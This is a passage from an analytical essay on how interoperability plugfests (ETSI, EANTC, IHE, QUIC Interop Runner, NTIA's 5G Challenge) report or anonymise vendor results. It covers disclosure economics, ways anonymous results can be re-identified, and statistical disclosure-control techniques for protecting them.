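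The choice of tests also differed. The difficult test 7.14.8 made up a quarter of the runs at the ninth event but only a tenth at the tenth. Without it, the success rates would have been 86.9% and 93.4%, and the gap would have shrunk from 8.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Comparing the same test across events is fairer. The pass rate rose from 73% to 81% on 7.14.8 and from 83% to 94% on 7.14.10. This suggests some real improvement, although the vendors and networks were not the same.

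At the NGSI-LD event, developers tested "brokers", programs that store data and pass it on to each other. ETSI's *1st NGSI-LD Plugtests* (2025) describes tests such as creating a record for a car park through one broker when part of the data belongs in another. Only three of the brokers could distribute requests like this, so the others only received them. Developers also fixed bugs during the event. With about 120 test scenarios, one more failure would lower the success rate by almost a percentage point. The brokers' 88% success rate can't show that they were less compatible than the radios, which scored 92.1% on different tests.

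What counts as one test also varies. More than half of the 538 test cases at the video surveillance event were repeats of three data-rate tests with longer cables, in steps of 100 metres up to a kilometre. A pair of products that failed at every length could add as many as ten failures for one test. Without the repeats, the success rate would have been 83.4% instead of 79.9%.

ETSI's descriptions can't be used as a scale for these rates, because it called the 83.3% of the ninth event "a very high degree of compatibility" but the 92.1% of the tenth only "a good degree". An event with a low rate may even be more useful, if vendors tried unfinished products and difficult functions. ETSI calls the failed tests very valuable, because vendors learn how to improve their products and sometimes discover errors in the standard.

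### Defects in the standard

ETSI published nine errors from the event as "observations" on the 3GPP specifications, without naming the vendors that had run into them. In its report, ETSI attributes one doubt only to "some vendor(s)".

One observation concerns requests for a user's location. When a server requests a handset's location, the handset should copy the request's identifier into its reply so that the server can match the two. But the accompanying message definition, which programmers work from, omits the identifier. One vendor might add the missing field while another follows the definition as written, and the server could then be unable to match replies to requests. ETSI recommends adding the field. To fix the problem, 3GPP needs the clause number and a description of the conflict, but doesn't need to know whose handset revealed it.

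ETSI lists one further problem separately because the specification is clear but impractical. To receive updates on other users' locations, a handset would have to accept incoming connections as a web server does, and firewalls usually block these. The report ends with practical advice, again without names, on matters that no specification settles. For example, some commercial handsets will not connect to a network that uses one of the standard test identifiers.

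Besides passing the observations to 3GPP, ETSI was preparing a new version of its test specification. According to ETSI, the sixth event, in 2021, had produced about eleven observations and 36 new test cases. These results stay useful for longer than the success rate because later vendors will build to the corrected text and run the added tests.

ETSI's NGSI-LD report reveals more. It lists, under the names of four brokers, the bugs that developers fixed during the week. For instance, Orion-LD and Stellio had both lacked a type of query that spans several brokers. Several of the brokers are open source, so anyone can inspect their code, and their developers probably had less to hide than the makers of commercial radios. All the listed bugs had also been fixed already, and ETSI did not give a pass rate for each broker.

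### The Ethernet Alliance's two reports

The Ethernet Alliance gives all participants an anonymous report and each vendor a private one. A vendor at an ETSI event can get similar information from its session reports and the running totals. But ETSI's totals give only the number of failures on each test, while the Ethernet Alliance's anonymous report describes the kinds of failure. A vendor that reads about a fault in another vendor's product can check its own for the same fault, even if the two products were never tested together.

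The public learns less detail. Johnson, who chairs the Ethernet Alliance's committee on high-speed networking, reported that about 90% of attempts to establish a link succeeded at the December 2025 plugfest. This was the group's first event centred on 224G, a new generation of Ethernet that sends about 224 gigabits per second over each lane. He said results for 112G, the older generation already in use, were worse, but gave no figure.

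In Lightwave, Chalupsky reported pass rates above 97% for the April 2019 event. Participants that year tested slower and more mature technology, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't mean that Ethernet equipment got worse. The 90% also refers only to whether two devices could establish a link, the first step in an Ethernet test. ETSI's verdicts cover every check in a test, so a 90% pass rate at an ETSI event would mean something different.

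The private report is most useful where a vendor can compare it with the anonymous one. At the 2025 event, participants measured whether optical modules conformed to the draft standard and whether they worked with other equipment. Johnson found no clear correlation between the two. A vendor whose module met every limit but failed to connect would therefore have reason to check the configuration or the combination of module and host device, not only the module.

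## Reports that name successful vendors, and reports that name every vendor

ETSI names the vendors at an event but does not link any result to a vendor. EANTC, an independent test laboratory in Berlin, and IHE, an organisation that promotes data exchange between health-care systems, name the vendors that pass. The OMG and the QUIC Interop Runner, a test service for an internet protocol, name the vendors that pass and those that fail. A US government contest for 5G equipment combined elements of these approaches.

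### EANTC's named successes

EANTC runs a yearly test of the equipment that carries traffic across telephone and data networks. In 2026 twelve vendors, including Cisco, Nokia and ZTE, brought 56 types of device to Berlin for three weeks, and EANTC staff checked the results. EANTC (2026) lists the combinations that passed, including the model number of each router. It leaves failed combinations out of its diagrams and mentions them only anonymously.

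The anonymous remarks can be vague. In one group of tests, a central controller calculated routes through the network and sent them to the routers. EANTC reports that "some devices" had limited support for SRv6, a method of steering traffic with instructions carried in each packet. Seven vendors took part, so a network operator that needs SRv6 knows to ask about it but can't tell which vendors' devices had limited support.

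EANTC normally excludes results that involve only one vendor. It makes an exception when a planned test between vendors fails and only one of them has a working implementation that complies with the standard. That vendor gets public credit, but readers can also tell that another vendor's product didn't work.

Readers can't calculate a pass rate from a report that lists only successes. EANTC counted more than 1,839 validated outcomes in 2026 but didn't report the number of failures. ETSI reports the pass rate but doesn't identify whose products failed.

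A missing result is also hard to interpret. In one 2026 test, two routers jointly connected a customer's site to the network and had to avoid sending the site's own traffic back to it. EANTC's *EVPN ELAN Multi-Homing Active-Active Using Argument over SRv6* lists five pairs of routers that passed. The routers came from five vendors, which makes ten possible pairs. Cisco's passed with each of the other four, and Ciena's passed with Nokia's. EANTC doesn't mention the other five pairs, which may have failed or may have gone untested.

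Incompatible encodings might explain some of the five missing pairs, but not all of them. The routers from Ciena, Cisco and Nokia encoded one field differently from those from HPE and Raisecom. Four of the missing pairs mix the two encodings, but Cisco's router passed with both HPE's and Raisecom's despite the difference. The fifth missing pair is HPE with Raisecom, which used the same encoding. The vendors may just have run out of time, as they did in one of the larger tests at the same event.

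### IHE's health-software events

At an IHE Connectathon, vendors of medical software test whether their systems can exchange data such as patient records and scans. A vendor registers its system for a role in a "profile", a set of rules for one task. To pass, the system must complete the required tests with the required number of partners.

IHE's *Connectathon Results Posted in Gazelle Test Management* (2021), a message to the vendors at a North American event, explains the grades. Besides "Pass", a vendor could receive "Did Not Complete", "Withdrawn", "Option Not Graded" or "No Peer". "No Peer" meant that nobody had registered a suitable system to test with, which IHE said was not the vendor's fault. Vendors had a week to dispute a grade. IHE then published only the passes and kept the other grades for the vendors' internal use. The general policy in IHE's *Connectathon Results* also rules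 out publishing that an organisation tried a test and didn't complete it.

IHE's public database covers 899 companies and 89 events since 2001. If a hospital finds no entry for a company under the profile it needs, the company may have not attended, skipped that profile, withdrawn, had no partner to test with, or failed. IHE could publish the "No Peer" grades to show which vendors had no partner. Failures would then account for a larger share of the remaining missing entries, which would weaken the protection for vendors that failed.

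IHE encourages vendors to advertise that they "completed Connectathon testing" of a particular role. It strongly discourages them from using the results to claim that they are better than competitors, and it may remove a company from the official list of participants for marketing that violates the spirit of the event.

### OMG's matrix and the QUIC Interop Runner

The OMG's table covers products that implement DDS, a standard for real-time data exchange between programs. OMG scores each pair and each product overall, and colours the scores from green (best) to red (worst). The sheets of individual tests show each product once as the sender of data and once as the receiver. A buyer who finds a failed test can therefore check whether the product also failed it with other partners. At an ETSI event, a buyer would need the confidential session reports to do this.

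QUIC is a protocol that carries web traffic. The QUIC Interop Runner automatically tests QUIC client programs against server programs and posts the results on a public page several times a day. Developers choose whether to take part. *Automating QUIC interoperability testing* (Seemann and Iyengar, 2020) reported that ten implementations were using the runner during development. The developers of Go, Google's open-source programming language, maintain software that connects their own QUIC implementation to the runner.

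A public failure probably does less harm when the tests run this often. A developer who fixes a bug in the morning may have a pass on the page by the evening, whereas a failure at a yearly event could remain the latest result for a year. Anyone can still look up the failure in the older runs.

### The 5G Challenge

In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and the Department of Defense offered up to $7 million in prizes for 5G equipment that worked with other vendors' equipment. Vendors entered radio units, which exchange signals with phones, and the base-station computers that control them. CableLabs, the neutral host, first tested each product alone against equipment that imitated the rest of the network. It then connected radio units to base-station computers in pairs. Finally, it tested whether a phone could move from one pair to another while connected.

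Under NTIA's *Official Rules 2023 5G Challenge* (2023), contestants that withdrew, were disqualified or failed the first laboratory stage could appear in later publications only anonymously. Once a product had passed that stage, NTIA could publish the vendor's name, partners and later-stage results. Security vulnerabilities stayed confidential throughout, as far as federal law allowed.

This gave vendors a chance to find serious faults before they risked being named as having failed. The protection was incomplete, because NTIA planned to announce the accepted contestants publicly, and readers could have noticed any that were missing from the list of passes. The problem didn't arise, because all nine products in the first laboratory stage passed, according to the Benton Institute's *2023 5G Challenge Update*.

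NTIA later published pass rates for three named pairs. Capgemini's computers with QCT and Benetel's radio unit passed 100% of the pair tests, Radisys with LIONS Technology passed 94%, and JMA Wireless with QCT and Benetel passed 91%. Mavenir and NewEdge also passed that stage, but NTIA's summary gives no percentage for them.

The original schedule, in Intelligence Community News' *NTIA, DoD announce 2023 5G Challenge contestants*, paired Capgemini with a radio unit from Fujitsu and AT&T, and GXC's computers with GXC's own radio unit. NTIA named Fujitsu and GXC among the winners of $100,000 for passing the first laboratory stage, but neither pair appears in its account of the later stages. NTIA doesn't explain why, although the rules allowed it to name failures in those stages. The pairs may have failed, withdrawn or had a scheduling problem.

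### Why silence can reveal failure

An argument in economics holds that sellers with good results will force nearly all the others to reveal theirs. Grossman applied it to product quality in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls it the "unraveling" argument and cites a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom.

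Suppose the quality of competing products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost, but buyers know only the spread. If every vendor kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 50 from each, so vendors above 50 would gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, buyers know that the remaining products lie between 0 and 50, and expect 25 from each. A vendor at 40, which benefited from silence when buyers expected 50, now gains by disclosing too.

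| Round | Vendors that have disclosed | Quality that buyers expect from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 50 | 25 |
| 2 | Above 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | Above 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | Above 6.25 | About 3.1 |

The cut-off halves each time, until only the worst vendor has no reason to disclose. Buyers then know every vendor's quality, even though nobody has published a failure.

Disclosure stops earlier if it has a cost. If that cost to a vendor equals 10 points of quality, vendors below 20 stay silent. Buyers expect a quality of 10 from the silent vendors, so a vendor at exactly 20 would gain 10 points by disclosing, which only offsets the cost.

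### Applying the argument to plugfests

The argument holds only if buyers know that a silent vendor has a result to hide. They can't know this if the list of participants is secret, as at UNH-IOL. Even a listed participant may not have attempted a particular test. Cisco wrote after one EANTC event that there had been no "capable interoperability partner" for some advanced functions of its switches, so a buyer who took the missing results for failures would have been wrong.

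A modest number of such cases is enough to stop the unraveling early. Suppose that one vendor in five can't run the test, for reasons unrelated to quality, so that these vendors average 50. The other four-fifths can disclose at no cost, and do so if their quality is above a cut-off *t*. The average quality of all silent vendors is then

(0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *t*/100).

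A vendor at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet, so *t* must equal this average, which makes *t* about 31. Buyers therefore assume a quality of about 31 for every silent vendor, whether it has a quality of 10 and is hiding its result or has a quality of 80 and had no partner. Just over half of the silent vendors are hiding a poor result, and buyers can't tell which ones.

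Vendors also need permission to disclose their results and a way to prove them. EANTC and IHE provide both for passing results by publishing the passes themselves. Bluetooth SIG's rules give vendors neither permission to disclose results nor a way to prove them.

The example also assumes that all buyers rank products the same way. But a server might pass its tests over 4G and fail them over 5G, which would matter only to some police forces. The article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog covers cases like this, where a seller that doesn't know its audience's preferences may prefer to stay silent. A vendor that can disclose each test result separately will find it harder to justify leaving one out, because a buyer who needs 5G will notice that it published only the 4G results.

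Even a vendor with good results may prefer not to disclose them. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *Strategic information disclosure*, show that this can happen even when disclosure is free, if it makes customers more sensitive to price and the resulting competition drives prices down. Interoperability results could well have this effect. A railway that knows its radios work with servers from five vendors, rather than just one, can make the five compete for its order.

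Finally, buyers have to notice that a vendor is missing from the list of successes and treat that as bad news. They often fail to do so in experiments and in real markets, especially when the market is complicated. A large network operator has engineers who read test reports closely, but a small hospital may look only for a supplier's name. It is safest to infer a failure when a named participant says it supports a basic function and most of its competitors have passed the test for it.

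### Advertising success at a confidential event

Motorola Solutions (2026) reports that at the May mission-critical event its server worked with other vendors' servers, with older TETRA radios, over 4G and 5G networks, and with other vendors' handset applications and dispatch consoles. The company names Teltronic, Druid and Enensys as partners for the network tests. It mentions no failures and doesn't say how many tests it ran.

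So at least one vendor advertises success even where individual results are confidential. At two other events that spring, ETSI let vendors announce only that they attended. If the same terms applied to this event, either ETSI approved or tolerated the vendor's account, or it interprets the rule more narrowly than its invitations suggest.

Outsiders can't check Motorola Solutions' account against ETSI's figures. The company presents the connection between servers as a main achievement and says this connection secured its place in the final report, but ETSI counted no test runs in that configuration. The company also mentions live demonstrations to observers, which may explain the difference. It says its link to TETRA worked "flawlessly", while ETSI counted twelve runs with such a link, one of which failed. Only the participants know whether Motorola Solutions took part in the failed run.

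Buyers therefore have to discount the claim, and one condition of the unraveling argument isn't met. A competitor that had seen a Motorola Solutions product fail couldn't contradict the account without breaching the NDA. If any vendor can claim success without proof, a buyer learns little from such a claim and even less from another vendor's silence.

A report that names only successful vendors helps readers check such claims, but only in part. After EANTC's 2018 event, Cisco's *MPLS + SDN + NFV World @ Paris2018* (2018) stated that Cisco and other vendors had observed no interoperability issues in one set of basic routing tests. A reader could look up Cisco's passes in EANTC's report, but would find it harder to confirm that there were no issues, because EANTC removes vendors' names from failures.

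### What buyers lose

EANTC tells potential participants that network operators use its reports to judge new technology, and that the reports help vendors meet the interoperability requirements in tenders. They also reduce the need for operators to run costly trials of their own. An operator gets these benefits only for combinations that passed. Each operator that wants to combine two routers that failed together in Berlin may have to pay to repeat the test and learn what EANTC's engineers already know.

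The operator could require every bidder to hand over its own plugfest results, including the failures, and treat a refusal as a bad sign. The InfiniBand Trade Association's rules would let vendors share these results under a separate NDA, but SNIA's rules, read literally, would not. Even a willing vendor might have to remove its partners' names, and then the operator would know that a product had failed but not which products it had been tested with.

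Anonymity may also delay fixes, since a vendor has less reason to hurry when its customers don't know about a fault. Database users have complained about this for decades, because many database licences forbid customers to publish the results of performance tests.

### DeWitt clauses

David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues tested several databases in the early 1980s and published the results. Oracle's was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, quotes DeWitt as recalling that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department head and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university refused. Database companies then began adding licence terms that banned publishing such tests, known as benchmarks. DeWitt noted that IBM still had no such ban in 2002.

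These "DeWitt clauses" also led researchers to anonymise results. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) cites them as a primary reason published benchmarks often compare unnamed systems. Dyck argued that the clauses had blocked improvements in speed and reliability, because faults were harder to discover and fix without public tests.

Like a DeWitt clause, a plugfest NDA hides poor results from buyers. But a DeWitt clause restricts customers who want to report how a finished product performs, while the NDA restricts competitors and observers admitted to a private event, often to see unfinished products. A hospital that wasn't at the plugfest can still buy the software, test it and publish the result, unless the licence also contains a DeWitt clause. The NDA therefore does less damage to public knowledge, provided somebody can afford to repeat the tests,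 which is easier with a database than with a national railway's radio system.

Databricks dropped its own clause in 2021. PlanetScale, another database company, has since replaced its clause with conditions, which Dicken sets out in *Transparency in benchmarking*. Customers may publish benchmarks if they use a fair method and disclose everything others need to repeat the test. Anyone who does so must also let PlanetScale test their products and publish the results. Dicken's reason for such conditions is that people often run benchmarks badly, sometimes on purpose. A plugfest organiser that wanted to name failures could similarly require a full description of each one and let the vendor repeat the test.

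PlanetScale still doesn't allow customers to publish results for beta features. EANTC defends its own confidentiality on similar grounds, saying that vendors often bring beta products, need a safe place to test them, and would be less willing to test them if it named the failures. EANTC's *Multi-Vendor MPLS & SDN Interoperability Test Report 2025* (2025) adds that vendors fix interoperability problems quickly after the event, so helping them is more productive than penalising them for trying something new.

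This is a good reason not to publish a named failure straight away. A report of a fault that the vendor repaired in March would mislead a customer who reads it in June. But it doesn't justify permanent anonymity, or anonymity for products already on sale. EANTC bases its statement about quick repairs on its own experience, and buyers can't check it because they don't know which products had the faults.

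## How an unnamed vendor can be identified

Re-identification means working out which vendor an unnamed result belongs to. A reader can do this without a leak by combining the published figures with something they already know, such as who took part or how their own product did.

A rival's engineer who sat in the session already knows whose product failed, but the report may help the people she talks to identify the vendor. A customer who hears that a certain server had trouble with multicast can check whether the report lists any multicast failures. The rumour is probably false if the report lists none, but easier to believe if it lists three.

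### Subtracting known results

Suppose that *n* vendors each bring one product and test it once with every other vendor's product. The organiser publishes only the total number of failures. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each vendor knows the results of its own *n* − 1. The number of pairs it doesn't know about is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 − (*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2.

A vendor can subtract its own failures from the reported total to learn how many pairs of other vendors failed. With three vendors, A knows how it did with B and with C, so only the pair B and C is left. If the report gives two failures and A saw one, then B failed with C. B and C can do the same subtraction, so all three vendors can work out every result from the anonymous total.

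With four vendors, there are three pairs that don't include A, namely BC, BD and CD. If one failure remains after the subtraction, A can't tell which of these pairs it came from. But each of the other vendors belongs to two of the three pairs, so each has a two-thirds chance of having been in the failed test. With 22 vendors, there are 210 such pairs, and each vendor's chance falls to 20 in 210, or 9.5%.

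Two vendors that pool their results have 2*n* − 3 in total, because they share one test. They do not know the results of the other (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/2 pairs.

| Vendors | Pairs tested | Unknown to one vendor | Unknown to two that pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 28 |
| 22 | 231 | 210 | 190 |

At a four-vendor event, two vendors that share their results can work out how the other two did together. At a 22-vendor event, pooling results hardly helps, because 20 vendors would have to cooperate to leave only one unknown pair. Extreme totals, however, can reveal results at an event of any size. If a vendor's own sessions account for all the failures, it knows that every other pair passed.

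An anonymous table of results for each pair of products reveals more than a total does. UNH-IOL promises its guests an anonymous table. If such a table used the same code for a product throughout, a vendor could look for the row that matches its own results. For example, if it passed with two partners and failed with the third, and only one row shows that pattern, the vendor has found its own code. The column with the failure belongs to the partner it failed with, so the vendor can then read that partner's other results.

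Information can be pooled without collusion. Smith and Elliot (2008) point out in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts* that one party may already hold information about several others. At the May 2026 MCX event, the vendors listed 17 clients but only three 4G and four 5G networks, so the supplier of a busy network probably saw many more results than the maker of a single client.

Smith and Elliot measure the risk as the chance that somebody who removes the entries they already know from a table will be left with an empty cell. Four of the MCX test cases had two passes and one failure. A company that took part in both passing runs could remove them and conclude that the remaining run had failed. If it took part in a random quarter of the event's 356 runs, its chance of having been in both was about 6%. For another test, with one pass and one failure, its chance of having been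 in the passing run was 25%. For a test with 33 passes, its chance of having been in all of them was practically zero.

In practice, the MCX participants had an easier way, through the running totals and the private wiki.

### What an outsider can infer

An outsider has no results to subtract, but can count the vendors on the published list of participants. If exactly one of *n* vendors failed and the outsider knows nothing else, each has a 1/*n* probability of being the one that failed. That is 4.5% with 22 vendors and 25% with four.

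A buyer is unlikely to drop a supplier over a 4.5% chance that it was the one that failed, but at 25% the buyer might ask for proof that it passed. The three vendors that passed would then have to show that the failure wasn't theirs, so anonymity at a small event can harm successful vendors too.

Suspicion seldom stays evenly spread across the vendors. TASSTA, one of the 22 server vendors at the MCX event, announced afterwards that it had confirmed its interoperability there. A vendor can confirm interoperability in general and still have a few failed runs. But if 18 of the 22 made such announcements and readers took them to mean that nothing had failed, readers would put the chance that any given one of the other four was the unnamed vendor at 25%, up from 4.5%.

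When every vendor in a group fails a test, reporting that fact reveals each vendor's result, however large the group is. The chapter *Frequency tables* in a European handbook for statistics offices calls this group disclosure. In its example, all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a resident is married also knows that they work full time. Similarly, if a report states that every dispatcher failed a test, a reader who has the list of dispatchers can tell which vendors failed.

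### The multicast results

ETSI lists only two suppliers of the component that the 24 multicast runs at the MCX event needed. Since 3 of those runs failed, at least one of the two suppliers was present at a failure. If each supplied the component for 12 runs and the failures fell at random, the chance that a given supplier was present at one or more of them is

1 − (12 × 11 × 10)/(24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 89%.

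The suppliers themselves can work out more exact figures. Suppose one of them took part in ten multicast runs and saw one failure. If every run used a single supplier's component, the competitor's was in the other 14 runs, with two failures. The handbook's chapter *Magnitude tabular data* describes the same problem with two mining companies in one region. If a statistics office publishes their combined turnover, each can subtract its own and learn the other's. Adding more runs to the row wouldn't help, because there would still be only two suppliers.

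Neither calculation shows that a multicast component was at fault, since each run also involved a client, a server and a 4G network. The standard may also have been the cause. ETSI found that the specifications leave the value of one mandatory field undefined for general-purpose multicast channels, so two vendors could fill it in differently. It is not public whether this caused any of the three failures, which may have had a single cause or separate ones.

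### Tests with a single run

Of the fourteen MCX tests that vendors ran only once, twelve passed and two failed. Anyone who learns which products took part in either failed run also learns that they failed together. That inference doesn't work for the test run most often, which had 7 failures in 37 runs, because a product known to have taken part may well have passed.

A vendor could accidentally reveal which tests it ran, for instance by mentioning in a brochure that it had tried a particular function at the event. Outsiders can look up test numbers in ETSI's *Plugtests scenarios for Mission Critical Services* (2023), where 7.2.64, for example, is sending an emergency alert.

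Without such a hint, the reader has to guess. For example, a failed run over 5G might involve two clients, a server, a dispatcher and a network, each from a different company. Any one of the 22 servers would have a 4.5% chance of being in that run, and any one of the four 5G networks would have a 25% chance. If all five products were equally likely to be at fault, the chance that a given network caused the failure would be 25% × 20%, or 5%, compared with about 0.9% for a given server. The network suppliers are the most exposed to suspicion because there are so few of them, even if their equipment works well.

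### Minimum cell sizes

National statistics offices have faced this problem for decades, because they publish tables about companies and people to whom they have promised confidentiality. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) describes their methods, known as statistical disclosure control, in detail.

The simplest protection is to withhold any figure based on too few contributors, usually fewer than three. A figure based on one contributor reveals its result to everyone, and a figure based on two lets each work out the other's. With three, no contributor can work out another's result without more information.

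Many offices set the minimum higher. Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's statistics office, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, mentions five as a common choice for business data. Ritchie (2022) argues in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* that only three has an objective basis, and that ten is popular because other people use it. He adds that a higher minimum always removes detail but doesn't always reduce the risk, since readers may recover the extra hidden figures from other tables.

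Requiring a minimum number of runs per test would remove many results from a plugfest report, because most tests have few runs. If ETSI had applied such a minimum to its table of MCX test cases, the table would have shrunk as follows.

| Minimum runs | Test cases shown | Runs shown | Failures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 356 | 28 |
| 3 | 41 | 326 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 260 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 171 | 14 |

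A minimum of three would have removed both single-run failures and kept over 90% of the runs. A minimum of ten would have removed seven-eighths of the test cases and half the failures.

The organiser should also count vendors as well as runs. The multicast row would meet a minimum of ten runs, but only two vendors supplied one of the components. A test with a dozen runs may have used the same server every time.

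Merging small entries removes less information than withholding them. ETSI could have combined the 22 test cases with one or two runs each into a single line showing 30 runs and 3 failures, and all the totals would still be correct. A vendor that had failed one of these tests could no longer tell from the public table whether others had failed it too, but ETSI could keep the full table available to participants.

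### Suppressing linked cells

If ETSI withheld only the multicast row, readers could recover it by subtraction. The event's totals are 356 runs and 28 failures, and the other rows add up to 332 and 25, which leaves 24 runs and 3 failures for multicast. To prevent this, statistics offices withhold at least one more figure, a practice they call secondary suppression.

How well the multicast suppliers are protected depends on which second row ETSI hides. The row for clients and servers over 5G has three runs and no failures. If ETSI hid that one, readers would still know that the two hidden rows together had 27 runs and 3 failures, which reveals almost as much as the multicast row alone. Hiding the main 4G row would protect the multicast suppliers much better, but the report would lose the results of 156 runs that didn't need protection.

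A bad choice of which figures to hide may protect nothing. Linehan and Dineen give an invented table of coal and uranium mines in two regions. The office hides all the uranium figures and then the whole row for one region. A reader can still calculate every hidden number by subtraction, using the overall total and the remaining figures.

The organiser must also remove percentages. If a report hid the number of multicast failures but gave 24 runs and a success rate of 87.5%, readers could work out that three runs failed. If the table of test cases lists the multicast tests separately, the organiser must remove those entries too. A plugfest report that breaks down the same runs in several ways would soon have more gaps than the sensitive results alone would require.

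### Dominance rules

A total with many contributors can still reveal one contributor's figure if that contributor accounts for most of it. If one company has 99% of a region's mining turnover, the regional total is a close estimate of the company's own turnover. Under a dominance rule, a statistical office withholds a total when the few largest contributors together account for more than a set share of it. Linehan and Dineen describe a common version that sets the limit at 80% for the two largest.

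A related rule, the *p*% rule, limits how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution. The office subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than *p*% of the largest contribution. The smaller the remainder, the more accurate the estimate.

In a plugfest table, each vendor's contribution could be its number of runs. If one server took part in 20 of 24 runs, a second in two, and two others in one each, the largest two would account for 92%, so the organiser would withhold the row. The other rule, with *p* set at 25, leads to the same decision because the remaining two runs are fewer than a quarter of 20. Withholding the row is reasonable because, if it had three failures, readers who knew that the main server had 20 runs could conclude that it passed between 85% and 100% of them.

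These rules assume that an intruder can tell who the largest contributor is. That is easy with mining companies, but harder at a plugfest if the organiser doesn't publish how many runs each product had. The rules would also be awkward to apply, because every run involves several companies. The organiser would have to check servers, clients, dispatchers and networks separately, and with three or four network suppliers many rows could fail. Rows for new functions would probably fail most often, because only a few vendors have built them. Buyers and standards bodies also have the least other evidence about those functions.

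### k-anonymity

Written descriptions can identify a vendor even when the report has no small numbers. The statistical guide *Measuring Risk* uses the term "quasi-identifiers" for details that together identify someone, such as being male, 14 years old and married. A dataset is *k*-anonymous if every such combination in it fits at least *k* people (here, vendors).

ETSI's list of declared functions shows that a few details can single out one server. The MCX event had 22 servers. Six supported multicast, four of those also connected to older radio systems, and only one of the four didn't support video. With *k* set at five, an organiser describing a fault could be no more specific than "a server with multicast".

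Reports of defects in the standard would lose nothing, but an account of a faulty product would become vaguer, and another vendor might not recognise the same fault in its own product. The organiser could instead stop publishing which functions each product supports, but then buyers would lose that information for every product. Even a large *k* doesn't hide a vendor's result when all the vendors that fit the description have the same result.

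### Added noise

An office can also publish every figure after changing some slightly at random, for example by rounding them randomly to multiples of three. A count of 1 then becomes 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 otherwise, so the figures are right on average.

A more advanced technique, the cell key method, comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The bureau gives each record a random number between 0 and 1. For each figure in a table, it adds up the random numbers of the records involved, keeps only the digits after the decimal point, and uses the result to look up how much to change the figure. The same group of records always gets the same change, so an intruder can't undo it by comparing tables.

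If the three multicast failures have the numbers 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is 1.8, and its fractional part, 0.8, is the key. In the example lookup table in *Frequency tables*, a count of 3 with a key of 0.8 goes up by one, so ETSI would report four failures. With 24 runs, the reported success rate would drop from 87.5% to 83.3%. A single failure would be reported as either zero or two, with equal probability.

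A change of one hardly matters in a census count of a thousand, but plugfest counts are often below five. The method also has to alter harmless figures, because otherwise readers would know which ones to trust. The rows then don't add up to the totals, so outsiders couldn't spot a mistake like the one in ETSI's railway report.

Vendors may also object to the noise, since these competitors had agreed on every verdict and would know the published numbers were wrong. The noise also would not stop participants who had seen the true totals during the event from identifying a vendor. The organiser could alter those totals as well, but vendors would then have no reliable figures to track their own progress.

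## Whether confidentiality brings vendors to the test

Merged rows, withheld figures and added noise make a report less useful to buyers. Many organisers accept this because they believe vendors would otherwise not attend. Chalupsky writes in Lightwave that vendors come to fix faults before their products reach the market, so confidentiality matters to everyone involved. A lecture at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, similarly explains that companies could bring their equipment to SIPit, a test event for internet telephony, and try it out because nobody who was absent could learn the results.

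The argument has four steps:

1. Vendors avoid tests if their failures will become public.
2. Confidentiality removes that fear.
3. More vendors therefore come, and they bring their products at an earlier stage.
4. The vendors fix the defects they find.

Some organisers give other reasons for confidentiality. ETSI says its NDA ensures cooperation between the companies at the event, and BACnet International presents its NDA as protection for sensitive information. An NDA could do both without attracting more vendors.

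### A decision rule

Taking part is worthwhile for a vendor if

*B* > *C* + *p* × *q* × *L*.

*B* is the benefit, mainly from finding faults early, and *C* is the cost in fees, travel and engineers' time. *p* is the chance that the product fails, *q* is the chance that the failure becomes public under the vendor's name, and *L* is the resulting loss. A ban on naming lowers *q*, but not to zero, because somebody may leak the result or readers may guess who failed, which is easier when there are few vendors.

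The table applies the rule to two imaginary makers of telephone servers, with *q* set at 100% if the organiser names failures and at 5% if it bans naming them.

| | Unfinished server | Mature server |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*B*) | €200,000 | €120,000 |
| Cost (*C*) | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Chance of failing (*p*) | 50% | 5% |
| Loss if the failure becomes public (*L*) | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
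| Net gain with naming | −€360,000 | €10,000 |
| Net gain with a ban on naming | €115,000 | €57,500 |

The ban changes the decision of the vendor with the unfinished server, which takes part if *q* is below 140,000 ÷ 500,000, or 28%. The vendor with the mature server takes part either way. A third vendor, for which the event is worth less than €60,000, would stay away even with perfect secrecy. A lower fee or a remote event would do more to attract it.

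Confidentiality therefore matters most to vendors that expect to fail and have a lot to lose. Their products also most need testing, which supports the organisers' case.

The rule leaves out what a vendor gains from a public success. If a published pass is worth €100,000 and the ban covers successes too, the maker of the mature server expects a net gain of €105,000 with naming and €57,500 without it, so it would prefer the public event. The other vendor would stay away from that event, because a 50% chance of €100,000 doesn't make up for an expected shortfall of €360,000.

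The value of *p* depends on how failure is defined. A vendor that runs twenty tests, each with the 92.1% pass rate of the May 2026 mission-critical event, has an 81% chance of at least one failure if the results are independent. But if almost every vendor fails something, buyers have little reason to single one out, so *L* is small. Vendors risk more in a test that gives each product a single grade.

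### The cost of a public failure

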